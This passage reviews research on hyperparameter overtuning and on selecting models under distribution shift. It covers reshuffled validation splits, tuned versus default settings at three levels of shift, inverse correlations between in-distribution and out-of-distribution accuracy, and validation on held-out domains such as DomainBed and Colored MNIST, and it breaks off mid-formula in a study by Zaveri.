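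Tuning more hyperparameters can do the same harm as searching longer. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier on thirteen standard datasets. The simple version had one scale setting for all input features, and the flexible version had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one, so its best configuration was at least as good. After tuning, however, the simple version had significantly lower test error on most datasets, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better validation score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

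Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave the problem a formal definition and measured how common it is. They credit Andrew Ng with an earlier warning, from 1997, that the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the configuration with the best validation score after $t$ trials. Overtuning is the amount by which its true loss exceeds that of the best earlier leader:

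$$\text{ot}_t = L_{\text{src}}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} L_{\text{src}}(\lambda^*_{t'}).$$

Overtuning cannot exceed the regret on the source distribution, which compares the final choice with every configuration tried, including those that never had the best validation score during the search. It also differs from the gap between validation and test scores, which can be large without any overtuning.

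To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement that any leader made over the first configuration. For example, if the first configuration has an error of 30%, the best leader 20% and the final choice 22%, then 2 of the possible 10 percentage points of improvement are lost, and the relative overtuning is 0.2. They call overtuning severe when this value is above 1, which means that the final choice is worse than the first configuration.

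They then reanalysed seven published tuning studies that had recorded both validation and test scores for every configuration. Most of the data were tabular, and the searches used random sampling or fixed grids. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10% had severe overtuning. One study had almost no overtuning, while two had overtuning in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

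These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved the test score by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the relative measure is unstable when there is little to gain. The 10% is therefore the share of the remaining runs that did harm, not the share of all runs. In most of the studies, the first configuration was a random draw. A carefully chosen default would be harder to beat, so tuning might do worse than it more often.

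To find out what affects overtuning, Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, on ten datasets, with different learning algorithms, sample sizes and validation methods:

- **Dataset size:** With 5,000 examples for training and validation instead of 500, the odds of any overtuning were about 47% lower. When it did occur, it was about a third smaller.
- **Validation method:** Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, validates on each in turn and averages the scores. It lowered the odds by about a quarter compared with a single split. Repeating it five times with different divisions lowered them by about 38%.
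- **Length of search:** The odds roughly doubled over the first half of the search and then levelled off.
- **Learning algorithm:** The odds for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, were about five times those for a regularised linear model.

The analysis is exploratory, and the percentages come from a statistical model without interactions between these factors. More data and better validation help, as one would expect if noise is the cause.

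Bayesian optimisation uses earlier validation scores to decide what to try next, so later trials could be more overfitted to the validation set than earlier ones, which should not happen under random search. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn tested this in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, using 64 datasets and 250 trials per search. Under Bayesian optimisation, the gap between validation and test scores grew over the search on 41 of 48 classification datasets, but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets. On a census dataset, validation accuracy kept improving after test accuracy had levelled off.

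Larger validation sets reduced this gap less under Bayesian optimisation than under random search. On the census dataset, the gap for configurations selected by Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times that of random search with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times with 5,000. Bayesian optimisation still found configurations with better test performance. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, it made overtuning slightly more frequent but about a quarter smaller when it occurred. The wider gap therefore doesn't justify going back to random search, though it is a reason not to trust the winning validation score as a forecast of performance.

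There is less evidence for language models. In a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) tuned the hyperparameters for fine-tuning four small language models on two classification tasks. Overtuning appeared in every combination of model, task and search method, and it grew over the 30 trials of each search.

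All of these studies drew validation and test data from the same distribution, so they measure only the harm from noise. In practice, distribution shift may do more harm. Schneider and colleagues cite an analysis of Kaggle machine learning competitions, in which entrants repeatedly check their models against the same public test set. The analysis found little overfitting to those test sets and attributed poor generalisation more to distribution shift.

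### Reshuffled splits

One remedy for noise that takes little extra computation is to change the validation set during the search. Developers normally split the data once and use the same split for every configuration. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) instead draw a new random split for each configuration. This can lead to a better final choice, even though it seems less fair because some configurations get easier validation examples.

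With a fixed split, similar configurations tend to have similar errors in their scores. If the validation set makes one poor region of the search space look good, every configuration in that region benefits, and all the configurations near the true optimum may score worse. Reshuffling makes these errors more independent. When a fifth of the data is used for validation, the covariance between the errors of two configurations falls to a fifth of what it was. Some configurations near the optimum are then likely to score well enough by chance to beat those in the poor region.

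Reshuffling also gives poor configurations more chances to win by luck, so it doesn't always help. Nagler and colleagues show, with a mathematical bound and simulations, that it works best when many configurations near the optimum are almost equally good and the errors in their scores are not strongly correlated. When the errors are strongly correlated, a fixed split moves all the scores up or down together, so the ranking stays nearly correct, and reshuffling makes it less accurate.

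Reshuffling matters most for a single split. In cross-validation, every example is used for validation once however the data are divided, so redrawing the parts changes little. In experiments on ten tabular datasets, a reshuffled single split gave about the same final test AUROC as ordinary five-fold cross-validation, while training one model per configuration instead of five. For log loss, which heavily penalises confident errors, reshuffling usually made results worse on small samples.

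Schneider and colleagues also found in their reanalysis that the effect of reshuffling depended on the setting. Across all metrics and validation methods taken together, reshuffling slightly increased the odds of overtuning. With a single split and AUROC as the score, it lowered those odds by about 23% and reduced the regret.

Reshuffling does not reduce mismatch, because every new split comes from the same source data. If 95% of source cases agree with a confound, about 95% of the cases in each reshuffled validation set will too. The theory behind the method assumes that future cases come from the source distribution, so its bound on regret does not cover a shift. Cross-validation and larger validation sets have the same limitation. All of these methods help a search find the configuration that performs best on the source distribution, so when $\rho$ is negative, making the search more reliable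 lowers performance in deployment.

Stopping the search early can limit the harm from mismatch, but it reduces any gain by the same proportion. In the model, stopping after 10 trials instead of 100 cuts the loss from 1.5 points to 0.9 when the correlation is −0.3, and cuts the gain from 2.0 points to 1.2 when it is 0.4. To know which case applies, a developer needs some evidence of how configurations perform outside the conditions that the training and validation data share.

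## When settings tuned on source data hold up after a shift

Lawal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They scored tuned and default settings at three distances from the source data. Other studies leave out the default settings and test whether the models that do best on source data also do best after a shift. Their results differ, partly because they used different sets of models.

### Tuned and default settings at three levels of shift

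Lawal and colleagues used seven engineering datasets. Besides the concrete, heating, aircraft-engine and roadside-sensor data described earlier, these cover a power plant's output, the drag on yacht hulls and the wear of a ship's gas turbine. The models predict a range instead of a single value. This 95% prediction interval should contain the true value 95% of the time.

They compared intervals using the Winkler score, where lower is better. The score is the width of the interval plus, if the true value falls outside, 40 times its distance from the interval. An interval 10 units wide therefore scores 10 if it contains the true value and 50 if it misses by one unit. Very wide intervals score badly, and so do narrow ones that often miss.

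With no shift, the test data were a random part of the source. The mild and hard shifts were based on a variable that could drift in use, such as the age of the concrete or the outdoor temperature. Under the mild shift, source and target both covered the whole range of this variable, but in different proportions. In six datasets, an example one standard deviation below the variable's average had an 82% chance of being in the source, compared with 18% for one a standard deviation above it. Under the hard shift, the target data in five datasets lay entirely beyond the source range. In the engine and roadside-sensor data, the inputs still overlapped, but their relation to the output changed.

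Every search used only source data. It held back a fifth of the training examples for validation, usually compared eight configurations, including the default, and refitted the winner on all the training examples. Eight methods, seven datasets and five random seeds gave 280 comparisons between tuned and default settings at each level of shift. Lawal and colleagues then checked whether larger gains over the default in validation went with larger gains on the test data. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values.

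| | No shift | Mild shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between validation gain and test gain | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Cases in which tuned beat default | 59% | 58% | 49% |

Gains carried over about as well under the mild shift as with no shift, but the correlation disappeared under the hard shift. These correlations were computed from gains across methods and datasets, not from scores within one pool of configurations, so they cannot be used directly in the earlier formula for the expected gain from a search.

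Even without a shift, tuning often failed to beat the default settings. Noise probably explains much of this, since some validation sets were tiny. For example, a search on the yacht data used about 31 validation examples.

The 49% does not mean that the default won the other 51% of cases, because a search sometimes returned the default itself. The figures that Lawal and colleagues give for each method imply that this happened in somewhere between 9% and 24% of the 280 cases. If those ties are part of the total, the default won no more than about 42%, so tuning under a hard shift did not hurt more often than it helped. However, the validation gains did not indicate whether tuning would help or hurt.

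The typical effects were modest. With no shift, the median Winkler score improved by 14% for one tree-based method and by 7% for another, NGBoost. Under the mild shift, only NGBoost's improvement, 15%, remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Under the hard shift, the median change was zero for most methods, and only NGBoost had a significant improvement, of 5%.

### The same kernel choice on two datasets

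The median change was zero, but some changes were very large, in both directions. The clearest cases come from Gaussian processes, which predict a value by combining the outputs of known examples, with the most weight on nearby ones. A function called the kernel sets how quickly this influence fades with distance, and therefore how quickly the prediction returns to an overall average and its interval widens away from the data.

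Lawal and colleagues let the search choose between a default kernel and two Matérn kernels, which assume a less smooth relationship. It chose a Matérn kernel in 28 of 35 runs. The table shows the share of hard-shift cases that fell inside the intervals, for the plain Gaussian process and for a version that rescales the intervals using held-out source data.

| | Default kernel | Tuned kernel |
|---|---|---|
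| Ship turbine, plain | 100% | 80% |
| Ship turbine, rescaled | 100% | 54% |
| Heating, plain | 8% | 48% |
| Heating, rescaled | 25% | 72% |

Tuning the rescaled version made its Winkler score 419% worse on the ship data and 60% better on the heating data. The plain Gaussian process achieved perfect coverage on the ship data, but its intervals were about twice as wide as the full range of the quantity it was predicting.

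Near the training data, known examples largely determine the prediction whichever kernel the developer uses. Source validation examples lie in that region, so they favour the kernel that best fills small gaps. How quickly the influence of known examples fades over long distances has little effect there but a large effect in the target. Whether the selected kernel also suits the target therefore depends on the physics of the problem. Lawal and colleagues suggest preferring kernels whose behaviour outside the data agrees with known physical trends, and reporting results for several kernels where extrapolation is likely.

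### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The results come from only seven datasets, and the five seeds repeat those datasets rather than adding new ones. If all 280 cases were independent, a measured correlation of 0.04 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.08 to 0.16. Because they are not independent, the uncertainty is larger, and a weak positive correlation under the hard shift remains possible.

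The correlation of 0.04 under the hard shift combines five extrapolation datasets with two in which inputs overlap, so it does not show whether tuning transfers better in one kind of problem than in the other. Each dataset has only one shift variable and one threshold. Three of the seven datasets come from simulators, and only the roadside sensor was in real use over time.

The searches were short, and the training sets had at most 3,000 examples. Lawal and colleagues think larger budgets would not change their overall conclusions, because default and tuned settings led to the same ones. That is a good argument for their main finding, that prediction intervals fail under extrapolation, but a weaker one for their finding about tuning, because a longer search could reach settings further from the default, with larger gains or losses on the target data.

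### Accuracy on the line

Studies of image and text classifiers have mostly found a closer link between source and target performance. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) review them in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, where ID (in-distribution) means source data and OOD (out-of-distribution) means shifted data. The best known is *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of many models before and after a shift. After rescaling to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line in almost every case. Miller and colleagues concluded that this could simplify development, because developers could concentrate on one measure.

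Mania and Sra (2020) offered an explanation that assumes source and target contain similar cases with similar frequency, and that a less accurate model is rarely right where a more accurate one is wrong. If the better model gets right everything the worse one does, and more, it scores at least as well on any mixture of the same cases, so a change in the mixture cannot reverse the ranking.

The earlier worked example does not meet the second requirement, because configuration B is right on many conflicting cases where A, which is more accurate on source data, is wrong. Confounds make this kind of disagreement likely, because relying on them makes a model more accurate on some cases and less accurate on others.

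A later study by Wenzel and colleagues (2022) found a linear relationship between source and target accuracy on only some datasets. On others, models with nearly the same source accuracy had very different target accuracy, no model did well on the target, or there was no clear pattern. They never found a trend of better source models doing worse after the shift. They still advised developers who want robust models to concentrate on reducing source error.

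### How the choice of models can hide a trade-off

Teney and colleagues found that source accuracy and accuracy on a new hospital can move in opposite directions in Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. They started from ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the last layer of each network ten times for each number of epochs from one to ten, which gave 1,000 models. Within most of the ten groups, more epochs raised source accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy on the new hospital. A hyperparameter search that chose the number of epochs by source accuracy would therefore have trained for too long.

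The differences in source accuracy were small, and the pattern was visible in some plots only when they were magnified. Teney and colleagues therefore trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that pushes models to rely on different features, which gave a much wider range of accuracies. In some groups, target accuracy first rose and then fell as source accuracy increased.

They then showed how a reasonable-looking experiment could fail to reveal this. They kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten starting networks in one plot. The falling pattern disappeared, and the models formed a vertical band, with similar source accuracy but widely different target accuracy. Fixing the training length had removed its effect, and the starting networks differed so much on the new hospital that plotting them together would have hidden that effect anyway.

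Tuning every model for source accuracy before the comparison has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark whose designers did this and then reported no correlation between source and target accuracy. All the tuned models scored 98–99% on source data, so there was hardly any variation in source accuracy to correlate with target accuracy.

Besides Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets with standard training methods and ten seeds each, and found inverse correlations between source and target scores on four. One of the four was a collection of scientific abstracts to sort into 172 subject categories, with source and target from different periods. Another was Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy as the target score. Waterbirds is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because its confound was built in on purpose, but the abstracts are ordinary data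 with an ordinary change over time.

Results from other groups also suggest that the relationship depends on the shift and on the models. Gokhale and colleagues (2022) found that source and target accuracy moved in opposite directions on three tests of logical inference between sentences, where the shifts were severe, and in the same direction on question answering, where the shifts were milder. Naganuma and colleagues (2022) tried a wider range of hyperparameters than earlier studies and found a range of patterns beyond a single line.

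In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) give a further reason to doubt a general rule. They argue that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to make accuracy on source data negatively correlated with accuracy after a shift. A model can use the irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels, and those features can then cause errors when their distribution changes.

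Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark can test whether a model relies on a confound only if the confound's relation to the label changes enough in the target to penalise models that use it. A benchmark that meets their conditions should not show a strong positive correlation between source and target accuracy. If the two do rise together, the reason may only be that the benchmark's confounds still predict the label in the target.

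The result from Teney and colleagues weakens the case for relying on source accuracy, but it does not show that inverse correlations are common. They say that the frequency of these correlations is hard to estimate. Many of their models also came from a method designed to produce unusual models that a normal search would rarely include.

For tuning, the pattern across epochs in ordinary models matters more than the dispute over whether source and shifted performance are linearly related in general. A linear relationship across many architectures, from poor to excellent, gives little assurance that source performance will rank candidates correctly at the end of a search, when the remaining candidates are versions of one good model.

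### Learning rates in medical image segmentation

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, report a measurement closer to an ordinary search. Their models outline polyps in bowel images and lesions in breast ultrasound scans and skin photographs. They trained some from scratch as U-Nets, a standard design for medical images, and adapted the others from DINOv2, a general image model pretrained on 142 million pictures. They scored the models with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1. They selected every setting on source validation images and used the scores from external collections only afterwards.

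The study ran six searches, five over the learning rate and one over how much of DINOv2 to adapt. In five of the six, another setting beat the selected one on at least one test set. This can easily happen even to a good setting, since one with an 80% chance of being best on each of three test sets would be best on all three only about half the time. Repeating one run with the same seed changed external scores by up to 0.013, so small differences between settings mean little.

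The choice of setting made little difference in one of the polyp searches, which compared four learning rates for a version of DINOv2 in which only the biases, a small set of parameters, can change.

| Learning rate | Source validation | ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T | External average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.744 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 | 0.827 | 0.709 |
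| 0.001 (selected) | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 | 0.863 | 0.757 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.859 | 0.736 |

The selected rate scored 0.009 below the best on ColonDB, which is within the noise, and had the highest average over the three external collections. All four rates ranked in the same order on validation as on the external average. In the corresponding search on skin images, the selected rate was 0.002 below the best average. Kutlusan and Li give such averages for only these two searches, so the loss in performance in the other searches that diverged is less certain. They do not claim that selecting on source data measurably reduced performance.

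On the breast images, searching over how much of DINOv2 to adapt did little harm. Going from the smallest to the largest of four adaptation sizes raised the validation score by 0.046 but changed each external score by less than 0.005. A developer who chose by validation score would have used a larger adaptation and gained almost nothing at other hospitals.

Source validation was a worse guide to the type of model than to the learning rate. On breast ultrasound, one U-Net scored 0.824 on source validation and the adapted DINOv2 scored 0.803, but on the two external collections the U-Net averaged 0.622 and DINOv2 averaged 0.709. A search that treated the type of model as another hyperparameter would have chosen the U-Net and scored 0.087 lower on the external collections, a far larger loss than any reported for the learning rate. With only 54 validation images, the U-Net's lead could be luck,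 but even a tie would have given no reason to choose DINOv2.

In a search on a quarter of the polyp images, a U-Net with heavier weight decay had the same source score as the original version, 0.795, and an external score 0.017 higher. That difference comes from single runs and is only just outside the noise, so it is weak evidence for heavier weight decay. The result for data augmentation, which alters training images at random, was clearer. A stronger version scored best on both source and external data, so an ordinary search on source data would have found it.

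### Checkpoints in activity recognition

Selection on source data lost more in a smartphone study. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, trained networks to recognise activities such as walking, running and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They ran 410,400 experiments with a protocol modelled on DomainBed, a standard test suite for models that must work in new domains. In one set of experiments, the target was a dataset missing from training. In the other, it was a new position on the body, such as the shin or the waist, with the same people and type of device.

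Each network trained for 10,000 steps, with an evaluation every 100 steps, which gave 100 checkpoints (saved versions of the network) to choose from. The normal rule kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on people held out from the source domains, while oracle selection kept the one that did best on the target. Both checkpoints came from the same training run, so they differ only in when training stopped.

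The gap was largest for networks that combined pretraining, an architectural change and a special training objective, all meant to help in new domains. The table shows these networks' average gain over ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Target | Checkpoint chosen on source data | Oracle checkpoint | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 2.31 | 4.31 | about 53% |
| New body position | 2.00 | 7.61 | about 26% |

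With a new body position, selection on source data achieved only about a quarter of the oracle's gain. The validation data came from new people, but always from datasets or body positions that were also in the training data. A checkpoint that had adapted closely to those positions could therefore still score well in validation.

These percentages overstate what a better rule could achieve, because chance inflates the oracle's score. If target accuracy varied between checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point and no lasting trend, the best of 100 independent checkpoints would be about 2.5 points above average. The effect is smaller when neighbouring checkpoints are similar, as they are here, but no rule based on source data could predict these fluctuations. Napoli and Borin also averaged the ten best combinations of methods, so the gains in both columns look larger than a typical developer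 would see.

Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of target, because both involved the same number of checkpoints. The performance lost by choosing checkpoints on source data also varied between networks. With a new dataset as the target, one architecture was 1.03 points worse than ordinary training when its checkpoint was chosen on source data, but 2.80 points better when it was chosen by the oracle. A developer relying on source data would have rejected that combination of methods because of when training stopped.

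The medical and smartphone results are compatible. A bad learning rate can leave a network poorly trained, so it does badly on both source and target data. Late checkpoints of a well-trained network have similar source scores, and the remaining differences between them may affect only target performance. Teney and colleagues also found their inverse correlation across training epochs.

### Overlap and the direction of the confound

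Tuning on source data is most likely to help when the source includes the kinds of cases that occur in deployment. The mild shifts in the engineering benchmark kept this overlap, and validation gains carried over. When the model has to extrapolate, the source contains no such cases, and reweighting cannot add them.

Settings tuned on source data can fail after a shift even when the inputs overlap, as happened with the roadside-sensor data. In one run, four methods produced intervals that contained between 93% and 97% of the true values on held-out hours from before December. From December to March, the intervals of a Gaussian process contained only 69–74%. A developer who validated on the earlier months would have had no warning of this drop. Coverage was still higher than under extrapolation. Across the methods that always give an interval, it averaged 81% on the two datasets with overlapping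 inputs and 46% on the five without.

When models use a confound, its relation to the label also has to stay much the same for the tuned settings to hold up. In the worked example, the search picks configuration A, which is still better than B if the confound agrees with the label in 93% of deployment cases. If they agree in 80%, the relation keeps its direction, but A is 5.8 points worse than B. If the relation reverses and they agree in only 5%, A is 42.6 points worse.

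Teney and colleagues propose that the size of a shift determines which pattern to expect. Small shifts would preserve the ranking of models, larger ones would leave it uncertain or reverse it, and extreme ones would leave no model that works. They call this ordering informal, and a developer would have trouble applying it because the measured distance between datasets does not reliably predict difficulty. Kutlusan and Li found that CVC-T, the polyp collection furthest from their training images, was also the easiest external one. All 60 of its images come from ColonDB, which as a whole was closer to the training data and much harder. Distance and difficulty did go together in the smartphone data. A new body position was easier to tell apart from the source than a new dataset with the phone in the same position, and selection on source data also lost the most there.

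A developer can use unlabelled examples from deployment to check whether they overlap with the source data, but needs labels, or knowledge of what produced a confound, to tell whether it is still related to the label in the same way. In the COVID-19 radiographs, for example, side markers were linked to diagnosis because of the way researchers had put the datasets together. There would be no reason to expect that link at a hospital that takes all its X-rays on the same equipment.

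## Validating on held-out domains, periods and units

A developer who expects a shift can choose validation data that differ from the training data in a similar way. If the source data come from five hospitals, for example, the validation set can be every patient from one hospital instead of a random fifth of all patients. This requires no deployment data, but it improves the choice of configuration only if the differences within the source data resemble those between the source data and the deployment data.

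### Splitting by unit

Many datasets contain several rows from the same engine or several images of the same patient. If a developer splits such data at random, rows from the same engine end up in both training and validation. A model can then score well in validation by recognising engines from the training set, which it can't do in deployment because the engines are new.

Suppose a model predicts how many more flights an engine will last. Suppose also that engine durability varies with a standard deviation of 20 flights, and that all other errors have a standard deviation of 5. Configuration A is flexible enough to identify each training engine and learn its durability. Configuration B learns only the general relationship between wear and sensor readings. For a new engine, A uses the durability of the training engine that looks most similar, which in this example is unrelated to the true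 value. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in flights.

| | Validation split by row | Validation split by engine | Deployment on new engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 5.0 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Configuration B | 20.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

The row-level split selects A, and the engine-level split selects B. More rows from the same engines would not change either choice. Splitting by engine makes the validation score noisier than you would expect from the number of rows. A validation set with 200 rows from each of 20 engines has 4,000 rows, but only 20 independent cases for judging durability.

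Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) measured a difference of this kind in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*. Their model screens photographs of the retina for 15 conditions. They inferred which of their 20,351 images showed the same patient by finding near-duplicates and matching blood-vessel patterns, which are unique to each person. The average AUROC was 0.976 when they split the images at random and 0.934 when they kept all of each inferred patient's images on the same side of the split.

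The drop varied by condition. The AUROC for glaucoma was still 0.995 under the stricter split. The F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms, was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three rare conditions with about 50 to 65 training images each. Under the split by image, every condition had an F1 score of at least 0.89.

Vasilev and colleagues did not test whether tuning on the two splits would lead to different configurations. A difference seems likely, because model size, regularisation and training length all affect how well a model can memorise individual patients.

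The patient-level figure may still be too high. The matching can miss pairs of images, such as when a cataract hides the vessels. The test patients also came from the same collections as the training patients, so the split tests performance on new patients but not on new clinics or cameras. In a trial on 68 real cases at one site, the system's accuracy was 64.7%. Accuracy and AUROC are not directly comparable, and the sample is tiny, but the result is no evidence that a patient-level split is enough.

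### Three selection procedures

When the target is a new domain, a whole domain is the obvious unit to hold out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared this with two other ways of selecting a configuration. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, the test suite that Napoli and Borin later adapted for smartphone data. At the time, researchers had proposed dozens of training algorithms for unseen domains, but they tuned them inconsistently, and some did not explain how they had chosen the hyperparameters.

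The three procedures work as follows:

1. **Pooled validation.** Split each source domain into a training part and a validation part. For each configuration, train one model on all the training parts and score it on all the validation parts together. Keep the configuration with the highest accuracy.
2. **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each configuration, train as many models as there are source domains, leaving out a different domain each time. Score each model on the domain it did not see and average the scores. Retrain the best configuration on all the source domains.
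3. **Oracle selection.** Train one model per configuration on the source domains and score it on labelled data from the target. Keep the best.

Pooled validation assumes that the target resembles the source domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that source and target domains are all random draws from a wider population of domains. Even if they are, three or four source domains are a very small sample. Oracle selection requires target labels, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to compare algorithms. They included it as a reference point and limited it to 20 evaluations on the target, one for each configuration, with no choice between checkpoints.

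They applied the procedures to nine training algorithms on seven image datasets. Each search tried 20 random configurations, and they ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Their best-known finding is that ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all source examples, did about as well as the specialised algorithms. Under each selection procedure, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

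They also found that pooled validation did better than leave-one-domain-out validation, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on a single artificial dataset, Colored MNIST. The table shows average target accuracy for ordinary training with and without Colored MNIST.

| Selection procedure | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% |
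| Oracle | 68.9% | 70.7% |

On the other six datasets, pooled validation was ahead by only 0.8 points. Oracle selection was a further 1.2 points ahead, mostly because it gained 5.5 points on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that no selection procedure works without assumptions about the target, and that an algorithm for new domains is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its hyperparameters. They do not conclude that pooled validation is the right method.

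### What happened to the gains on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in two colours. The label indicates whether the digit is low or high, but a quarter of the labels are wrong on purpose, so a rule that uses only the digit's shape is right at most 75% of the time. Colour is a confound that agrees with the label in 90% of cases in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

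Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training algorithm meant for such data. It looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every source domain. The table compares its results with those of ordinary training, averaged over the three targets and on the reversed domain alone.

| Selection procedure | Ordinary, average | IRM, average | Ordinary, reversed domain | IRM, reversed domain |
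|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 52.0% | 51.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

IRM was 11.7 points better than ordinary training with oracle selection, but 0.2 points worse with pooled validation. Some IRM configurations avoided the confound, but nothing in the source data led either search to pick them.

Leaving out a domain didn't help with the reversed target because a rule that uses only colour scores higher than the shape rule on both source domains. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other, so the colour rule scores 90% or 80% when one of them is held out, and 85% when validation cases are pooled. The shape rule is right in at most 75% of cases each time. In the target domain, the colour rule is right in only 10% of cases.

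Leave-one-domain-out validation did much worse on the other two targets. Ordinary training reached about 46% on both, compared with about 73% with pooled validation. This is probably because removing a domain changes what the network learns. For these targets, the source data include the reversed domain and one normal domain. Across the two, colour agrees with the label about half the time, so a network trained on both has to use shape. When one is left out, colour predicts the label well in the other, and the network learns to use it. It then scores only 10–20% on the left-out domain, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so leave-one-domain-out validation would favour configurations that barely train. This fits the results of close to 50% for several of the algorithms.

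This dataset is extreme, since ordinary domains seldom contradict each other so directly. But it shows that a held-out domain can give misleading scores even when it contains the conflicting cases that pooled validation lacks.

### A held-out domain that weakens the confound

A fixed validation domain avoids the change in training data. The developer sets one domain aside for validation only and trains every configuration on the others. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared this with pooled validation, using the same training domains for both.

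One of their tasks was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They trained on patients from three regions of the United States, validated on patients whose region was not recorded, and tested on patients from a fourth region. To create a confound, they gave the model a copy of the true label that was sometimes wrong. It was wrong in 50% of validation cases, which made it useless there, and in 90% of test cases. They varied how often it was wrong in training. The table shows the test AUROC after ordinary training.

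| Copied label wrong in training | Selected by pooled validation | Selected on the held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on average | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 30% on average | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 50% on average | 0.865 | 0.865 |

With a strong confound, validating on the held-out domain more than doubled the AUROC, although the result varied a lot between repetitions (standard deviation 0.087). The AUROC was still far below the roughly 0.87 the model reached without the copied label. With a weaker confound, the choice of validation data made almost no difference. A selection rule can only choose among the trained models, and ten configurations may not include one that ignores the confound.

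On the unmodified data, validating on a held-out domain was no better than pooled validation. For a model that detected eight conditions in chest X-rays, with a Spanish hospital as the target, the AUROC was 0.862 with pooled validation and 0.845 with a held-out collection. For mortality prediction, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.879 and 0.871. These differences are small enough to be noise.

The large gain came from a validation domain that the researchers had deliberately placed between training and test. To look for such a domain, a developer needs to know roughly which confound will weaken. For example, a hospital that uses a different X-ray machine for its sickest patients is a poor validation domain if all the training hospitals do the same.

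### Two searches with a domain-aware score

Zaveri tested more directly whether leaving out source domains helps a hyperparameter search. The first of the two studies used PACS and Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. Each of the four image styles or product types served as the target in turn.

The domain-aware search trained three models for each configuration, each without one of the source domains. Let $A_e(\lambda)$ be the accuracy on source domain $e$ of the model trained without it. The search maximised a score that gives half the weight to the average and half to the worst domain:

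$$J(\lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}_e\,A_e(\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\min_e A_e(\lambda).$$

Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. The ordinary search maximised the pooled validation score. Zaveri ran each version with random search and with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves through the search space towards the best-scoring configurations found so far. Each search tried 100 configurations and ran ten times.

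With particle swarm optimisation, the domain-aware score changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83). On the reviews it changed accuracy by −0.34 points (95% interval −0.65 to −0.05) and did worse in nine of the ten repetitions. A weak search probably doesn't explain these results, because particle swarm optimisation found configurations with higher source scores than random search did for both versions of the score.

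Zaveri then tried a score with three quarters of the weight on the average. It gained 0.31 points on PACS, mostly from sketches, and lost 0.41 on the reviews. The gain on PACS is weak evidence, because the new score beat pooled validation in only four of the ten repetitions and Zaveri tried it after seeing the target results.

### A rule fixed before the test

The second study separated the design of a selection rule from its test. Zaveri scored a pool of 64 configurations on every target in two image collections, VLCS and Office-Home, and used the results to design one rule. It has two steps:

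1. Keep the 16 configurations with the best pooled validation scores.
2. Among these, choose the one with the highest value of

$$R(\lambda) = \bar{A}(\lambda) - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e}\big(A_e(\lambda) - \bar{A}(\lambda)\big)^2},$$

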